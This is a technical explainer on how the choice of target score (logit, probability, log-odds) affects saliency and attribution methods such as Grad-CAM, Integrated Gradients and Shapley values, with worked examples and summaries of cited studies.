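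Even at moderate confidence, the raw logit can dominate ReST. In the running example with dog at 0.60, ReST gives the three features 3, 2.8 and 2.0, the same order as the logit, with the fur first. Like the logit, ReST is also sensitive to any input-dependent amount that a model adds to all its logits. The log-odds would have avoided both the vanishing factor and the raw logit, but the paper's ablation didn't include them.

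That ablation compared three scores for Grad-CAM on ResNet-18, using ImageNet validation images and the predicted class as the target. Most of the measures track the model's confidence after multiplying the image by the heatmap, which darkens everything outside the highlighted regions, or after darkening the highlighted regions instead.

| Measure | Logit | Probability | ReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in confidence with only the highlighted regions (lower is better) | 30.20 | 32.55 | 18.71 |
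| Percentage of images whose confidence rises with only those regions (higher is better) | 23.72 | 21.41 | 33.92 |
| Average drop in confidence without those regions (higher is better) | 42.20 | 38.89 | 51.90 |
| Coherency: similarity to the heatmap recomputed from the masked image (higher is better) | 95.93 | 96.23 | 97.65 |
| Complexity: how much the heatmap highlights in total (lower is better) | 27.58 | 28.87 | 38.68 |
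| Combined score from average drop, coherency and complexity (higher is better) | 77.80 | 76.38 | 77.22 |

ReST wins on the first four measures, narrowly on coherency and by a wide margin on the others. It also highlights about 40% more than the logit does. A heatmap that keeps more of the image tends to preserve the model's confidence, and removing a larger area tends to reduce it, whether or not the map is a better explanation. According to the paper, a fake method that gives equal weight to almost every pixel can get nearly perfect results on three of these measures. The plain logit comes first on the combined score, which penalizes large highlighted areas.

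The ReST column also seems to come from the wrong row of the paper's main results. Its six values are identical to those for ShapleyCAM, a new method that also uses second derivatives. The values for Grad-CAM with ReST are 18.73, 33.77, 51.89, 97.51, 38.84 and 77.10, in the order of the table. The differences are too small to change the comparison.

The formula implies that ReST and the logit give nearly the same map when the model is very confident, so the large gap between their scores must come mainly from less confident predictions. The ablation therefore provides little evidence about how well ReST corrects saturation. A breakdown by confidence would have been more informative.

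### Temperature and calibration

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme without changing the predicted class. With two classes and T = 2, a margin of 10 between the logits becomes 5. This makes the gradient of the probability about 73 times larger, even though dividing the logits by 2 also halves their gradients.

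Temperature only rescales the explanation of a logit or a logit difference, since the gradient of $z_c/T$ is the original gradient divided by T. For the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds, temperature also changes how much each rival class counts. In the explanation of dog's log-odds, for example, cat has a weight of 0.75 and rabbit 0.25 at T = 1, but the weights are 0.63 and 0.37 at T = 2.

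Changing the temperature can reorder the features. Suppose short ears raise dog's logit at a rate of 1 and lower rabbit's at a rate of 3. The ears then score 1 against cat and 4 against rabbit, while the leash scores 2 against both. At T = 1, the weighted averages are 1.75 for the ears and 2 for the leash. At T = 2, they are 2.10 and 2, so the ears overtake the leash. The gradient also divides both values by T, but this doesn't affect their order. Very high temperatures approach Wang and Wang's mean contrast, which weights all rivals equally, and very low ones approach their max contrast, which counts only the strongest rival. With two classes there is only one rival, so temperature can't change the order of a gradient map.

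People mostly use temperature scaling to calibrate a model, which means making its confidence match its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model makes predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% of them are correct. Scafarto and colleagues compared the saliency maps of five image classifiers, covering three datasets, before and after calibration. They used temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration, which fits a linear transformation of the log-probabilities and can change the predicted class. Calibration reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.07–0.20 to 0.01–0.06.

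The maps changed most for two methods that use only the model's output on altered images. Meaningful Perturbation searches for a small, smooth mask that lowers the probability, and RISE averages thousands of random masks, weighting each by the model's probability for the masked image. Input gradients and Integrated Gradients changed less. Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT changed so little in early tests that the study left them out.

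The softmax algebra explains much of this pattern. Temperature calibration changes the gradient at a single input only by rescaling it and by changing the weights of the competing classes, and normalization removes the rescaling. Meaningful Perturbation trades off the probability against fixed penalties on the mask, so the scale of the probability affects which mask is best. RISE averages probabilities, so changing the shape of the curve between logits and probabilities can change how it ranks pixels, even with two classes.

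Scafarto and colleagues also report that calibration improved the maps from these two methods. After calibration, confidence fell faster when they blurred pixels in the map's order of importance, and Meaningful Perturbation did best at the temperature that calibrated the model. They measured the fall on the calibrated model's own probabilities, so calibration changed the measure as well as the maps. As a control, they divided each curve by its starting confidence and found that random maps gave similar curves before and after calibration. They caution that there is no consensus on how to validate explanations and that this test seems to favour methods that highlight whole regions.

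A temperature fitted on ordinary photographs may not suit masked ones. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, found that models frequently give unreliable probabilities on the altered images that perturbation-based methods use. Their method, ReCalX, recalibrates the model for these explanations while preserving its original predictions. In their experiments, the explanations then agreed better with human perception and with the locations of objects. However, a model that relies on the background should produce a map that disagrees with both. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) also analyses theoretically how poor calibration biases these methods.

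Temperature is therefore part of the target score whenever the score depends on the softmax. Two users can explain the same network's decision on the same image and get different attribution rankings because one of them first calibrated the network with temperature scaling. Temperature scaling can't cause this disagreement if both users take gradients of a logit or of a logit difference.

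## What does saturation do to Integrated Gradients and Shapley values?

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values compare the input with a baseline, so they still give usable attributions where the gradient at the input has vanished. Suppose the log-odds for "dog" rises from 0 at the baseline to 20 at the input, which takes the probability from 0.5 to almost exactly 1. At the input, the gradient of the probability is only about 2 × 10⁻⁹ times the gradient of the log-odds. Both methods satisfy completeness, so they still divide the full change of 0.5 among the features, but saturation affects each feature's share.

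### How Integrated Gradients weights the path

Write L for the log-odds. Since the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of L at every point, Integrated Gradients on the probability gives feature i

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

with p and the derivative taken at each point of the path from the baseline x′ to the input x. The integral for the log-odds is the same without p(1 − p). In a single gradient map, this factor rescales every feature equally, but along a path it varies and is largest where p is near 0.5. Features therefore earn credit mainly for what they do while the probability is moving.

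*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes path methods as dividing the path into small steps and giving each feature a share of the change in the target score during each step. For Integrated Gradients, a feature's share is its contribution to that change divided by the step's total change. The factor p(1 − p) cancels in that division, so the shares are the same for the probability and the log-odds, and the target score only determines how much each step counts.

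Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) show in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* that putting arbitrary weights on the points of the Integrated Gradients path generally breaks completeness. With the weight p(1 − p), the attributions for the log-odds add up exactly to the change in the probability instead of the change in the log-odds.

In practice, a program evaluates the gradient at a limited number of points, so it can miss a short stretch where the probability changes. Suppose the log-odds rises steadily from −20 to 20 in the first tenth of the path and then stays flat. With 20 evenly spaced points, one lands where the probability is 0.5, and the attributions for the probability add up to about 5 instead of 1. With 300 points, the error almost disappears. A user can detect the problem by comparing the sum of the attributions with the actual change in the score.

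### When the two explanations are proportional

For a model with one sigmoid output and a linear logit $z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the choice between logit and probability only changes the scale of the Integrated Gradients attributions. The derivative of $z$ with respect to $x_i$ is always $w_i$, so Integrated Gradients on the logit gives feature $i$ an attribution of $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$.

On the straight path, z changes at a constant rate, equal to its total change Δz. The chain rule gives $dp/d\alpha = p(1-p)\,\Delta z$, and integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

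$$\int_0^1 p(1-p)\,d\alpha = \frac{\Delta p}{\Delta z}$$

The attribution for the probability is therefore $w_i(x_i - x'_i)\,\Delta p/\Delta z$. Every feature's logit attribution is multiplied by the same number, which is positive because p rises with z. The signs and the order of the features stay the same, however saturated the model is at the input. (If Δz is zero, p is constant along the path and the common factor is p(1 − p).)

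*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) computes Integrated Gradients on the logit of such a single-output model to avoid saturation in the sigmoid and get more stable and informative attributions during training. If the logit is linear, this choice can't change how features rank for any one input. But Δp/Δz differs between inputs, so the choice could still affect training that combines attributions from many inputs.

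The proof fails when the logit is non-linear and features act on it at different stages of the path. Suppose the log-odds start at −4. The ears raise them to 4 over the first half of the path and then have no effect. The whiskers raise them from 4 to 14 over the second half.

| Feature | Integrated Gradients on the log-odds | Integrated Gradients on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ears | 8 | 0.964 |
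| Whiskers | 10 | 0.018 |

The whiskers contribute more evidence, but they get almost no attribution for the probability because it is already 0.98 when they start to affect the output. This attribution depends on how the model responds to half-faded images, which may have little to do with how it handles the real one.

With a softmax over three or more classes, the explanations can differ even if every logit is linear. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for one softmax output. The paper applies it to an attention weight, which determines how much a language model draws on one earlier token, but the algebra is the same for a class probability. The formula computes the softmax derivative from the probabilities at each point on the path, so the weights on the other logits change along the path.

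Suppose dog's logit stays at 0, while a long muzzle steadily lowers cat's logit from 10 to −20 and a long tail lowers rabbit's from 3 to −3. Integrated Gradients on dog's logit gives both features zero. On dog's log-odds, the muzzle gets 8.75 and the tail 4.25, but on dog's probability, the muzzle gets about 0.26 and the tail about 0.69. Cat is the main rival for the first 29% of the path, during which dog's probability rises to only about 0.13. The rest of the rise happens while rabbit is the main rival, so the tail gets most of the credit.

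### Flat stretches in the logit

The path can saturate even when the target score is a logit. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, tested the common assumption that Integrated Gradients mainly collects gradients from the part of the path where the output changes. They used the logits of image networks trained on ImageNet. In one example, the logit for "harvester" rose during the first third of the path from a grey image and then stayed nearly constant.

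They split each path at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its total change, and computed the attributions for the two parts separately. By completeness, the attributions from the flat part add up to only 10% of the total. But large positive and negative attributions can cancel in that sum, and the flat part dominated the map.

| Average | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
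| Fraction of the path before the split | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Size of the flat part's map relative to the other part's (L2 norm) | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Cosine similarity of the full map to the map from the changing part | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity of the full map to the map from the flat part | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The gradients in the flat part were smaller, but there were more of them. Miglani and colleagues then removed pixels in order of attribution and measured the gap between the effects of removing the top-ranked and bottom-ranked pixels. On Inception-v3, the gap was 0.284 for the changing part alone, 0.249 for the full path and 0.157 for the flat part. The order was the same on the other two networks. The maps from the changing part also varied less when the researchers added small random noise to the image.

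They considered how a softmax would affect this problem. If the rival logits are ignored, the softmax multiplies the target logit's gradient by p(1 − p), where p is the target class's probability. This shrinks the noisy gradients if the logit flattens while p is near 1, but gives them the most weight if it flattens while p is near 0.5. The rival logits also matter in a network with a thousand classes, so this analysis covers only part of the difference between the logit and the probability.

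Later methods changed either the weights or the path. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) multiplies each gradient by the rate at which the target score is changing along the path. In tests on 5,000 ImageNet images and three networks, it did best in all twelve comparisons with other methods. On ResNet-101, its deletion score (lower is better) was 0.108, compared with 0.181 for standard Integrated Gradients and 0.148 for Miglani and colleagues' truncated version. Part of the gain came from placing more sample points where the score changes. In an ablation, the method scored 0.135 with evenly spaced points and 0.110 with adaptive ones.

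The extra weight can break completeness, which Walker and colleagues claim their method satisfies whenever the score never decreases along the path. By Kamalov and colleagues' formula, however, the method's attributions add up to the integral of the score's squared rate of change along the path. In one of Walker and colleagues' examples, a single feature goes from 0 to 2 while the output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Standard Integrated Gradients gives that feature 1, which matches the change in the output, but the new method gives it 2. Their paper is also unclear about the target score, which they call the output logit but define as a function with values between 0 and 1.

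Kamalov and colleagues' method gives the most weight to the end of the path near the input, the part that Miglani and colleagues found noisy. In its simplest form, the weight rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. They prove that this cuts the variance from random gradient noise to a third of its value in standard Integrated Gradients. For a linear model, it also halves the attributions, so the standard deviation of the noise becomes about 15% larger relative to them.

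Other researchers kept the weights and replaced the straight-line path. *IG2* (2024) builds a path from the model's gradients to avoid flat regions. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a path that restores an image's large-scale structure before its fine detail. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, the difference between insertion and deletion scores was 0.342 for this method, 0.182 for *IG2* and 0.159 for standard Integrated Gradients. *EAP-GP* (2025) addresses saturation in the search for circuits, the groups of model components that carry out a task. It uses either a logit difference or a probability difference as its target.

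Improving the integration path is separate from changing the target score. A path can avoid regions where the logit is flat and still lie mostly where the probability is close to 0 or 1.

### Shapley values on two scales

Shapley values depend on the model's outputs with different sets of features present, not on half-faded inputs, so saturation affects them through the probability the model outputs for each set. In the ears and whiskers example, suppose the ears alone raise the log-odds from −4 to 4 and the whiskers alone raise them to 6. The Shapley values on the probability are then 0.483 for the ears and 0.499 for the whiskers, whereas Integrated Gradients gave 0.964 and 0.018.

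A second example shows how the scale can change a Shapley ranking. A model has log-odds of 3 when all features are absent. Feature i adds 3, feature j subtracts 2.9 and feature k adds 5, whichever other features are present.

| Features present | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.9526 |
| i | 6.0 | 0.9975 |
| j | 0.1 | 0.5250 |
| k | 8.0 | 0.9997 |
| i and j | 3.1 | 0.9569 |
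| i and k | 11.0 | 0.99998 |
| j and k | 5.1 | 0.9939 |
| i, j and k | 8.1 | 0.9997 |

For the log-odds, each feature's Shapley value equals its effect, because that effect is the same in every order of adding the features. For the probability, a feature's effect depends on which features were added before it. Adding j first lowers the probability by 0.428, and j comes first in two of the six possible orders. Adding j after i alone lowers it by 0.041, and after k alone by 0.006. In the two orders where j comes last, it lowers the probability by 0.0003. Averaging over all six orders gives j a Shapley value of −0.150. The same calculation gives 0.089 for i and 0.109 for k.

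| Feature | Shapley value, log-odds | Shapley value, probability | Integrated Gradients, probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | 3.0 | 0.089 | 0.028 |
| j | −2.9 | −0.150 | −0.027 |
| k | 5.0 | 0.109 | 0.046 |
| Total (before rounding) | 5.1 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

From largest to smallest effect, the features are k, i, j on the log-odds and j, k, i on the probability. Feature j moves from last to first because it pushes the model from a confident prediction toward 0.5, where the probability is most sensitive. Features k and i push the model further into the flat region, so they get most of their credit from orderings in which j comes earlier and has already lowered the probability, which they then raise.

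For the last column, we assume that the log-odds is linear in the features, so Integrated Gradients keeps the order k, i, j even when applied to the probability. Its path adds all three features at the same time, and the log-odds stays between 3 and 8.1. The path never reaches the state where only j is present, which has a log-odds of 0.1 and accounts for most of j's Shapley value.

The signed order, from most positive to most negative, is k, i, j in every column. For Shapley values, this holds whenever the features' effects on the log-odds are additive. If k adds more than i, then adding k to any set that contains neither gives a higher probability than adding i to the same set. The difference between their Shapley values is a positively weighted sum of these differences in probability, so k has the larger Shapley value. Each feature also keeps its sign. A change of scale can therefore alter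 the order of two such features by absolute size only if one has a positive effect and the other a negative one. Heatmaps of absolute values and lists of the "most important" features rank positive and negative effects together, so a change of scale can reorder them.

### Interactions depend on the scale

Two features interact if the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. The three features in the example don't interact on the log-odds, but they do on the probability. Alone, i raises the probability by 0.045 and k raises it by 0.047. Together they raise it by 0.047 rather than 0.092, so someone looking only at probabilities would call them redundant. Features i and j interact positively, since i adds 0.432 when j is present and only 0.045 when all other features are absent.

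Features whose effects are additive on the probability can also interact on the log-odds. Suppose a model starts at a probability of 0.50, one feature adds 0.20, another adds 0.25, and both together raise it to 0.95. On the log-odds, the features add 0.85 and 1.10 separately but 2.94 together, so they have a positive interaction of about 1.0. A model that is additive on one scale generally has interactions on the other because the function that converts between them isn't linear.

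### The logit link for models that return only probabilities

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) applies Shapley values to decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed list of options in a single pass and generate no explanatory text. Commercial decision models often give users no access to logits or gradients. The paper illustrates saturation with a medical note that contains two redundant warning signs. Removing one of them lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

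If the second warning sign also added 1.7 to the log-odds, removing both signs would lower the log-odds to 1.1 and the probability to 0.750. The first removal would lower the probability by 0.046 and the second by 0.192. Leaving out one sign at a time would give each sign 0.046, whereas each sign's Shapley value on the probability would be 0.119, because it averages over both orders of removal. On the log-odds, both methods would give each sign 1.7. Averaging over sets of features or explaining the log-odds instead of the probability can therefore recover the credit that saturation hides.

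Delaunay does both. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs for many sets of features. A link function transforms those outputs before the fit. A logit link converts each probability to log-odds, so KernelSHAP explains the log-odds instead, with no extra calls to the model. Delaunay calls this version S1-SHAP and credits the link to Lundberg and Lee.

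The conversion fails for probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, so Delaunay clips them to between 0.0001 and 0.9999, which limits the log-odds to ±9.21. He also tried clipping constants ten times larger and ten times smaller. The rank correlations between the resulting attributions were above 0.998, and the top five features stayed the same, so the rankings are stable, but the sizes of the attributions may not be. In the i, j, k example, clipping at 0.999 changes the values from 3, −2.9 and 5 to about 2.1, −1.8 and 3.6, without changing their order.

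When absent features take their values from several reference inputs, as in one of the value functions that Sarpong and Commey describe, the user must also choose whether to average the probabilities and convert the result to log-odds, or to average the log-odds directly. For two references with log-odds of 0 and 8, the first method gives 1.10 and the second gives 4. Delaunay avoids this choice by deleting the absent words.

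The audit tested whether the attributions highlight the right words by giving models an artificial rule, such as "classify this note as immediate if it contains either of two code words". It kept the cases where the model followed the rule.

| Rule | Code words found, leaving out one word at a time | Code words found, KernelSHAP on probability | Code words found, KernelSHAP with logit link | Rule type recovered, probability | Rule type recovered, log-odds |
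|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two words | 71.4% | 100% | 100% | 82.1% | 100% |
| Any of three words | 64.3% | 100% | 100% | 57.1% | 89.3% |
| Both of two words | 100% | 100% | 98.1% | 100% | 92.0% |

Averaging over sets of features was enough to find the code words, and the logit link added nothing. The link did help recover the type of rule from the interactions between pairs of words when any one word was sufficient. It did slightly worse when the rule required both words. A missing word then leaves the probability near zero, where the logarithm magnifies small fluctuations. The test also relies on a known rule. For an ordinary prediction, a negative interaction between two words on the probability scale could mean that either word suffices, or only that both add independent evidence to an already confident prediction, as i and k do.

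In the audit, Delaunay also removed the highest-ranked words from ordinary inputs. The logit link did significantly better when he measured the resulting drop in log-odds (adjusted p-value 0.004), but he found no detectable difference in the drop in probability (0.606). The advantage was therefore detectable only on the scale the method was fitted to, so the test doesn't settle which scale is better. In one emergency note that the paper prints in full, both versions of KernelSHAP ranked the same five words in the same order, with "seizing" first.

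The evidence has other limits. Each rule that needed only one word had 28 usable evaluations across four models, and the most detailed test of the rankings used 100 inputs and the smallest model. Delaunay also says that his medical notes come from templates rather than hospital records, that his test sets have balanced classes, unlike real traffic, and that he ran compressed versions of the models on a single graphics card.

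### The case for the probability scale

Saturation is also a real property of the probabilities that people use to make decisions. A hospital may call a doctor when the probability of an emergency passes a threshold, and an insurer may multiply the probability of a claim by its cost. Once a prediction is nearly certain, more evidence for it rarely changes what anyone should do, and an explanation on the probability scale gives that evidence little credit.

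The probability attributions also add up to a change that people can easily understand. In the i, j, k example, they add up to a rise from 95.3% to 99.97%, whereas few readers could interpret a rise of 5.1 in the log-odds. If the predicted event costs 1,000 euros, the features change the expected cost by about +89, −150 and +109 euros, for a total of about 47. Separate log-odds attributions can't be converted this way, because the effect of a given change in log-odds on the probability depends on the starting point.

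But a user can easily misread the individual values. Feature j has a Shapley value of −0.150, yet removing it from the full input would raise the probability by only 0.0003. Its value mostly reflects its effect when i and k are absent. The log-odds attributions have a more stable meaning in this model, where i multiplies the odds by about 20, j divides them by 18 and k multiplies them by 148, whatever order the features are added in.

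Log-odds also make it easier to see differences that matter when errors are rare. Raising the probability of a correct decision from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds less than 0.01, but it cuts the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. In log-odds, that increase is about as large as the one from 0.5 to 0.99.

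## Is the explanation of a single logit well defined?

A model's probabilities determine its log-odds, log-probabilities and logit differences, but not its logits, because adding the same amount to every logit for an image leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount differs from image to image.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, worked out what this means for attribution. Take any function g of the input and add it to every logit:

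$$\tilde z_c(x) = z_c(x) + g(x) \quad \text{for every class } c$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels. The probabilities, the cross-entropy loss and their gradients therefore stay the same. But the gradient of each logit becomes $\nabla z_c + \nabla g$, where $g$ can be any differentiable function. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

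Suppose the running example has a fourth feature, the background sky, which affects none of the three logits. We then add g = 5 × sky − 2 × leash to each logit.

| Feature | Dog's logit, original model | Dog's logit, altered model | Dog's log-odds, both models | Dog's probability, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Leash | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.48 |
| Muzzle | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.60 |
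| Sky | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The two models give identical probabilities for every image, but in the altered model the sky is the most important feature for the dog logit, and the leash has no effect on it.

### Equivalent models with different heatmaps

In most classifiers the last layer is linear, so each logit is a weighted sum of the features computed by the layers below. Adding the same vector to every class's weights therefore adds the same function to every logit. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) built two last layers that differ only in this way and explained the class "bighorn" with layer-wise relevance propagation. In a grid of images from different classes, 65.7% of the positive attribution fell on the correct image with one layer and 11.9% with the other.

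Oh and Noh (2025) point out in *Beyond Softmax* that subtracting a large constant from all the last layer's weights also turns positive contributions into negative ones. A heatmap that sets negative values to zero then loses regions it highlighted before, although the probabilities haven't changed.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the problem on VGG19, an image network trained on ImageNet. They added the same quantity to every logit, computed from one corner of the network's last feature maps. Grad-CAM on the logit then highlighted that corner whether the target was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Grad-CAM on the probability gave the same maps as before, as it must, because adding the same quantity to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. They show a few examples but don't measure the size of the effect on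 the logit maps.

Someone who tests only the altered model's predictions can't detect the change, and further training on the usual loss won't remove it, because the loss doesn't depend on the added quantity. Lerma and Lucas therefore suggest that anyone with access to a model repository could use this as an attack. They distinguish the effect from a heatmap that exposes a real flaw, such as a network that recognizes horses by a watermark, because the alteration gives the highlighted corner no influence on the prediction.

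Shifts also matter when developers use heatmaps during training. In *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, Setpal and Liu (2026) considered training networks to ignore the background by penalizing background regions in the map for a logit. They used HiResCAM, whose values for a class add up to its logit when the last layer has no bias terms. They prove that adding the same pattern, whatever it is, to every class's map leaves the probabilities unchanged. A network could therefore reduce the penalty by changing its maps without relying any less on the background.

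### Does Integrated Gradients need probabilities?

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to satisfy "implementation invariance", which requires that two networks get the same attributions if they give the same output for every input. Whether the method meets this requirement depends on what counts as the output. The original and altered dog models have different logits, so their attributions may differ if the output is the logit. But the models always give the same probabilities. If the output is the list of probabilities, Integrated Gradients on the logit violates the requirement, because it gives the altered model extra attributions that add up to the change in g between the baseline and the input.

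Integrated Gradients gives equivalent models the same attributions whether it explains the probabilities or a function of them, such as the log-probability, the log-odds or the logit difference. Lerma and Lucas, in their comparison of the two scores, take the output to be the probabilities and conclude that Integrated Gradients can use only those, which is too strict.

They generally favour probabilities, and think these may give more robust results with methods that collect gradients along a path, such as Integrated Gradients and RSI Grad-CAM. They accept logits for Grad-CAM and its relatives because the gradients of probabilities can vanish, but they fooled Grad-CAM on logits in their own VGG19 demonstration.

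A gradient can be a poor guide even when the target score is well defined. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss can greatly change its gradient, and hence the gradient of the probability. For a single pixel x, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by 10. This is a milder problem than the free shift in the logits, because the original and altered models no longer behave identically, and occlusion on the loss would change by at most 0.002.

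### Why logit gradients look sensible anyway

If the gradient of a logit can be anything, it is odd that in ordinary networks it so often highlights the object. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that the logits also describe which images are likely. Their account treats the exponential of a logit as an unnormalized probability density for the image and the class together:

$$p(x, c) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{Q}$$

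The constant Q makes the density add up to 1 over all images and classes. Dividing p(x, c) by its sum over the classes gives the softmax, so any softmax classifier can be interpreted this way. The gradient of the dog logit is then the gradient of the log-density of dog images. It shows which changes would make the image more typical of dogs under this density, which the network was not trained to learn.

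On this reading, a logit has two parts:

$$z_c = \log p_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The log-probability measures how likely the class is given the image. The other term is the log-density of the image regardless of class, up to a constant. Its gradient is the probability-weighted mean of the logit gradients. For the leash, dog's logit gradient of 2 splits into 0.8 from the log-probability and 1.2 from the log-density. For the fur, the whole gradient of 3 comes from the log-density. Adding g to the logits changes only the log-density term.

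The account also fits the success of the pictures generated by Simonyan and colleagues, since maximizing the dog logit means searching for the most typical dog image under the implicit density.

Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesized that logit gradients look meaningful to the extent that this density resembles the real distribution of images. To test this, they trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and used score-matching to make the resemblance better or worse. Score-matching fits the gradient of a model's log-density to that of the data and doesn't require Q. In practice it adds two terms to the training loss: the sum of the logit's second derivatives with respect to the pixels, and half the squared length of its gradient. Minimizing them makes real images lie closer to peaks of the density. The second derivatives take a lot of computation, so they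 estimated the sum from how the logit changes when small random noise is added to the image.

They also trained one network with "anti-score-matching", which pushes the sum of second derivatives up instead of down, and another with a penalty on only the length of the gradient. To judge the densities, they generated images by increasing each network's logit and tested whether a separately trained classifier could recognize them.

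| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) | Generated images recognized as the intended class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| Score-matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87 | 16.40 |
| Gradient-length penalty | 76.60 | 80.07 |

They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least relevant and tracked accuracy, because they had advised against judging such deletion tests by logits. Accuracy held up best for the score-matched and gradient-penalized networks and worst for the anti-score-matched one, as the hypothesis predicts. The order was similar on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten classes.

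The experiment supports a link between the density and the quality of the gradients, but it doesn't isolate the cause. The gradient penalty produced better images than score-matching without targeting the density, so the improvement may come from smoother logits. Results also depended heavily on the settings. When two of them were varied, the share of recognized images ranged from 41% to 86% among networks with more than 70% accuracy, and the low end is worse than ordinary training. The ordinary network assigned higher density to noisy images than to real ones, so its implicit density can't closely resemble the real density.

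One of Srinivas and Fleuret's tests is hard to interpret. They used the gradients of all four networks to explain the *ordinary* network, and the gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalized networks identified its unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. They count this as evidence for better explanations. But the other networks' gradients contain no information about the ordinary network, so they may have done better simply by locating the object.

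There is separate evidence that the common part of the logits can vary with an image's appearance. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021), which reconstructs images from their logits, found that changing an image's brightness shifted the logits of a network trained to resist adversarial perturbations. This happened even though, as the paper notes, training does not encourage a classifier to link image features to common shifts.

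### Are the logits fixed once the weights are?

A user explains one network with one set of weights rather than a whole family of equivalent models. In that network, the dog logit is a definite function of the image with a definite gradient, so its explanation is well defined as an account of a number inside the network. In the altered VGG19, for example, the corner does raise every logit.

This reply doesn't show that explaining a single logit explains the decision, because the network's behaviour depends only on differences between logits. A feature that changes every logit by the same amount changes the explained logit but not the behaviour. The reply also fails when someone compares the heatmaps of two networks, since the heatmaps could differ only because of g.

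How much the shift g matters in practice depends on how training affects it. Cross-entropy has zero gradient with respect to g. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026), a study that trains on mixed logits from a weak and a strong model, shows that the loss also has zero curvature in this direction. So the starting weights and the optimizer determine the shift.

The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to logit k is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for every other class. These derivatives sum to zero, so in a linear last layer, plain gradient descent never moves the average of the classes' weight vectors from its random starting value. With 1,000 classes, that average is about 1/32 as long as a typical starting vector, and weight decay shrinks it further. The logits of such a network therefore add up to nearly the same total for every image, so g can vary only slightly, and each logit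 is nearly a function of the probabilities.

This makes the shift argument matter less in practice for many standard image networks, though not for a network that somebody has altered on purpose. It also gives a partial alternative to the density account, which is that logit gradients may look sensible because they are already close to a comparison with the average class. The protection doesn't extend to training with the Adam optimizer, which rescales the step for each weight separately, so the steps no longer sum to zero and the average can drift.

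Some training recipes do fix the shift, by adding a penalty called z-loss. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) writes it as

$$\lambda\Big(\log \sum_j e^{z_j} - c\Big)^2$$

where λ sets the penalty's strength and c is a chosen constant. Adding 10 to every logit raises the log of the sum by 10, so this penalty, unlike cross-entropy, responds to the shift. If it succeeded perfectly on every image, each logit would equal the log-probability plus c. Its gradient would then be well defined, but it would also vanish for confident predictions, just as the log-probability's does.

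### Training with a separate binary loss for each class

Another option is to train the model with binary cross-entropy. Each class then has its own sigmoid, which gives the probability that the class is present, for example that the image shows a dog. Adding 10 to every logit would raise all of these probabilities and sharply increase the loss. Each logit is the log-odds of its class, so the class's probability determines it completely.

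To test how much this matters, Gairola and colleagues froze a trained image network and trained a new linear last layer on ImageNet, using either ordinary cross-entropy or binary cross-entropy. The table gives their results for layer-wise relevance propagation on ResNet-50, using the same image-grid test as before. MoCov2, BYOL and DINO are methods for training the underlying network without labels.

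| Training of the frozen network | Accuracy, cross-entropy (%) | Accuracy, binary (%) | Localization, cross-entropy (%) | Localization, binary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCov2 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 50 | 80 |
| BYOL | 70.1 | 69.3 | 48 | 66 |
| DINO | 71.2 | 70.6 | 52 | 92 |
| With labels | 75.5 | 75.6 | 9 | 32 |

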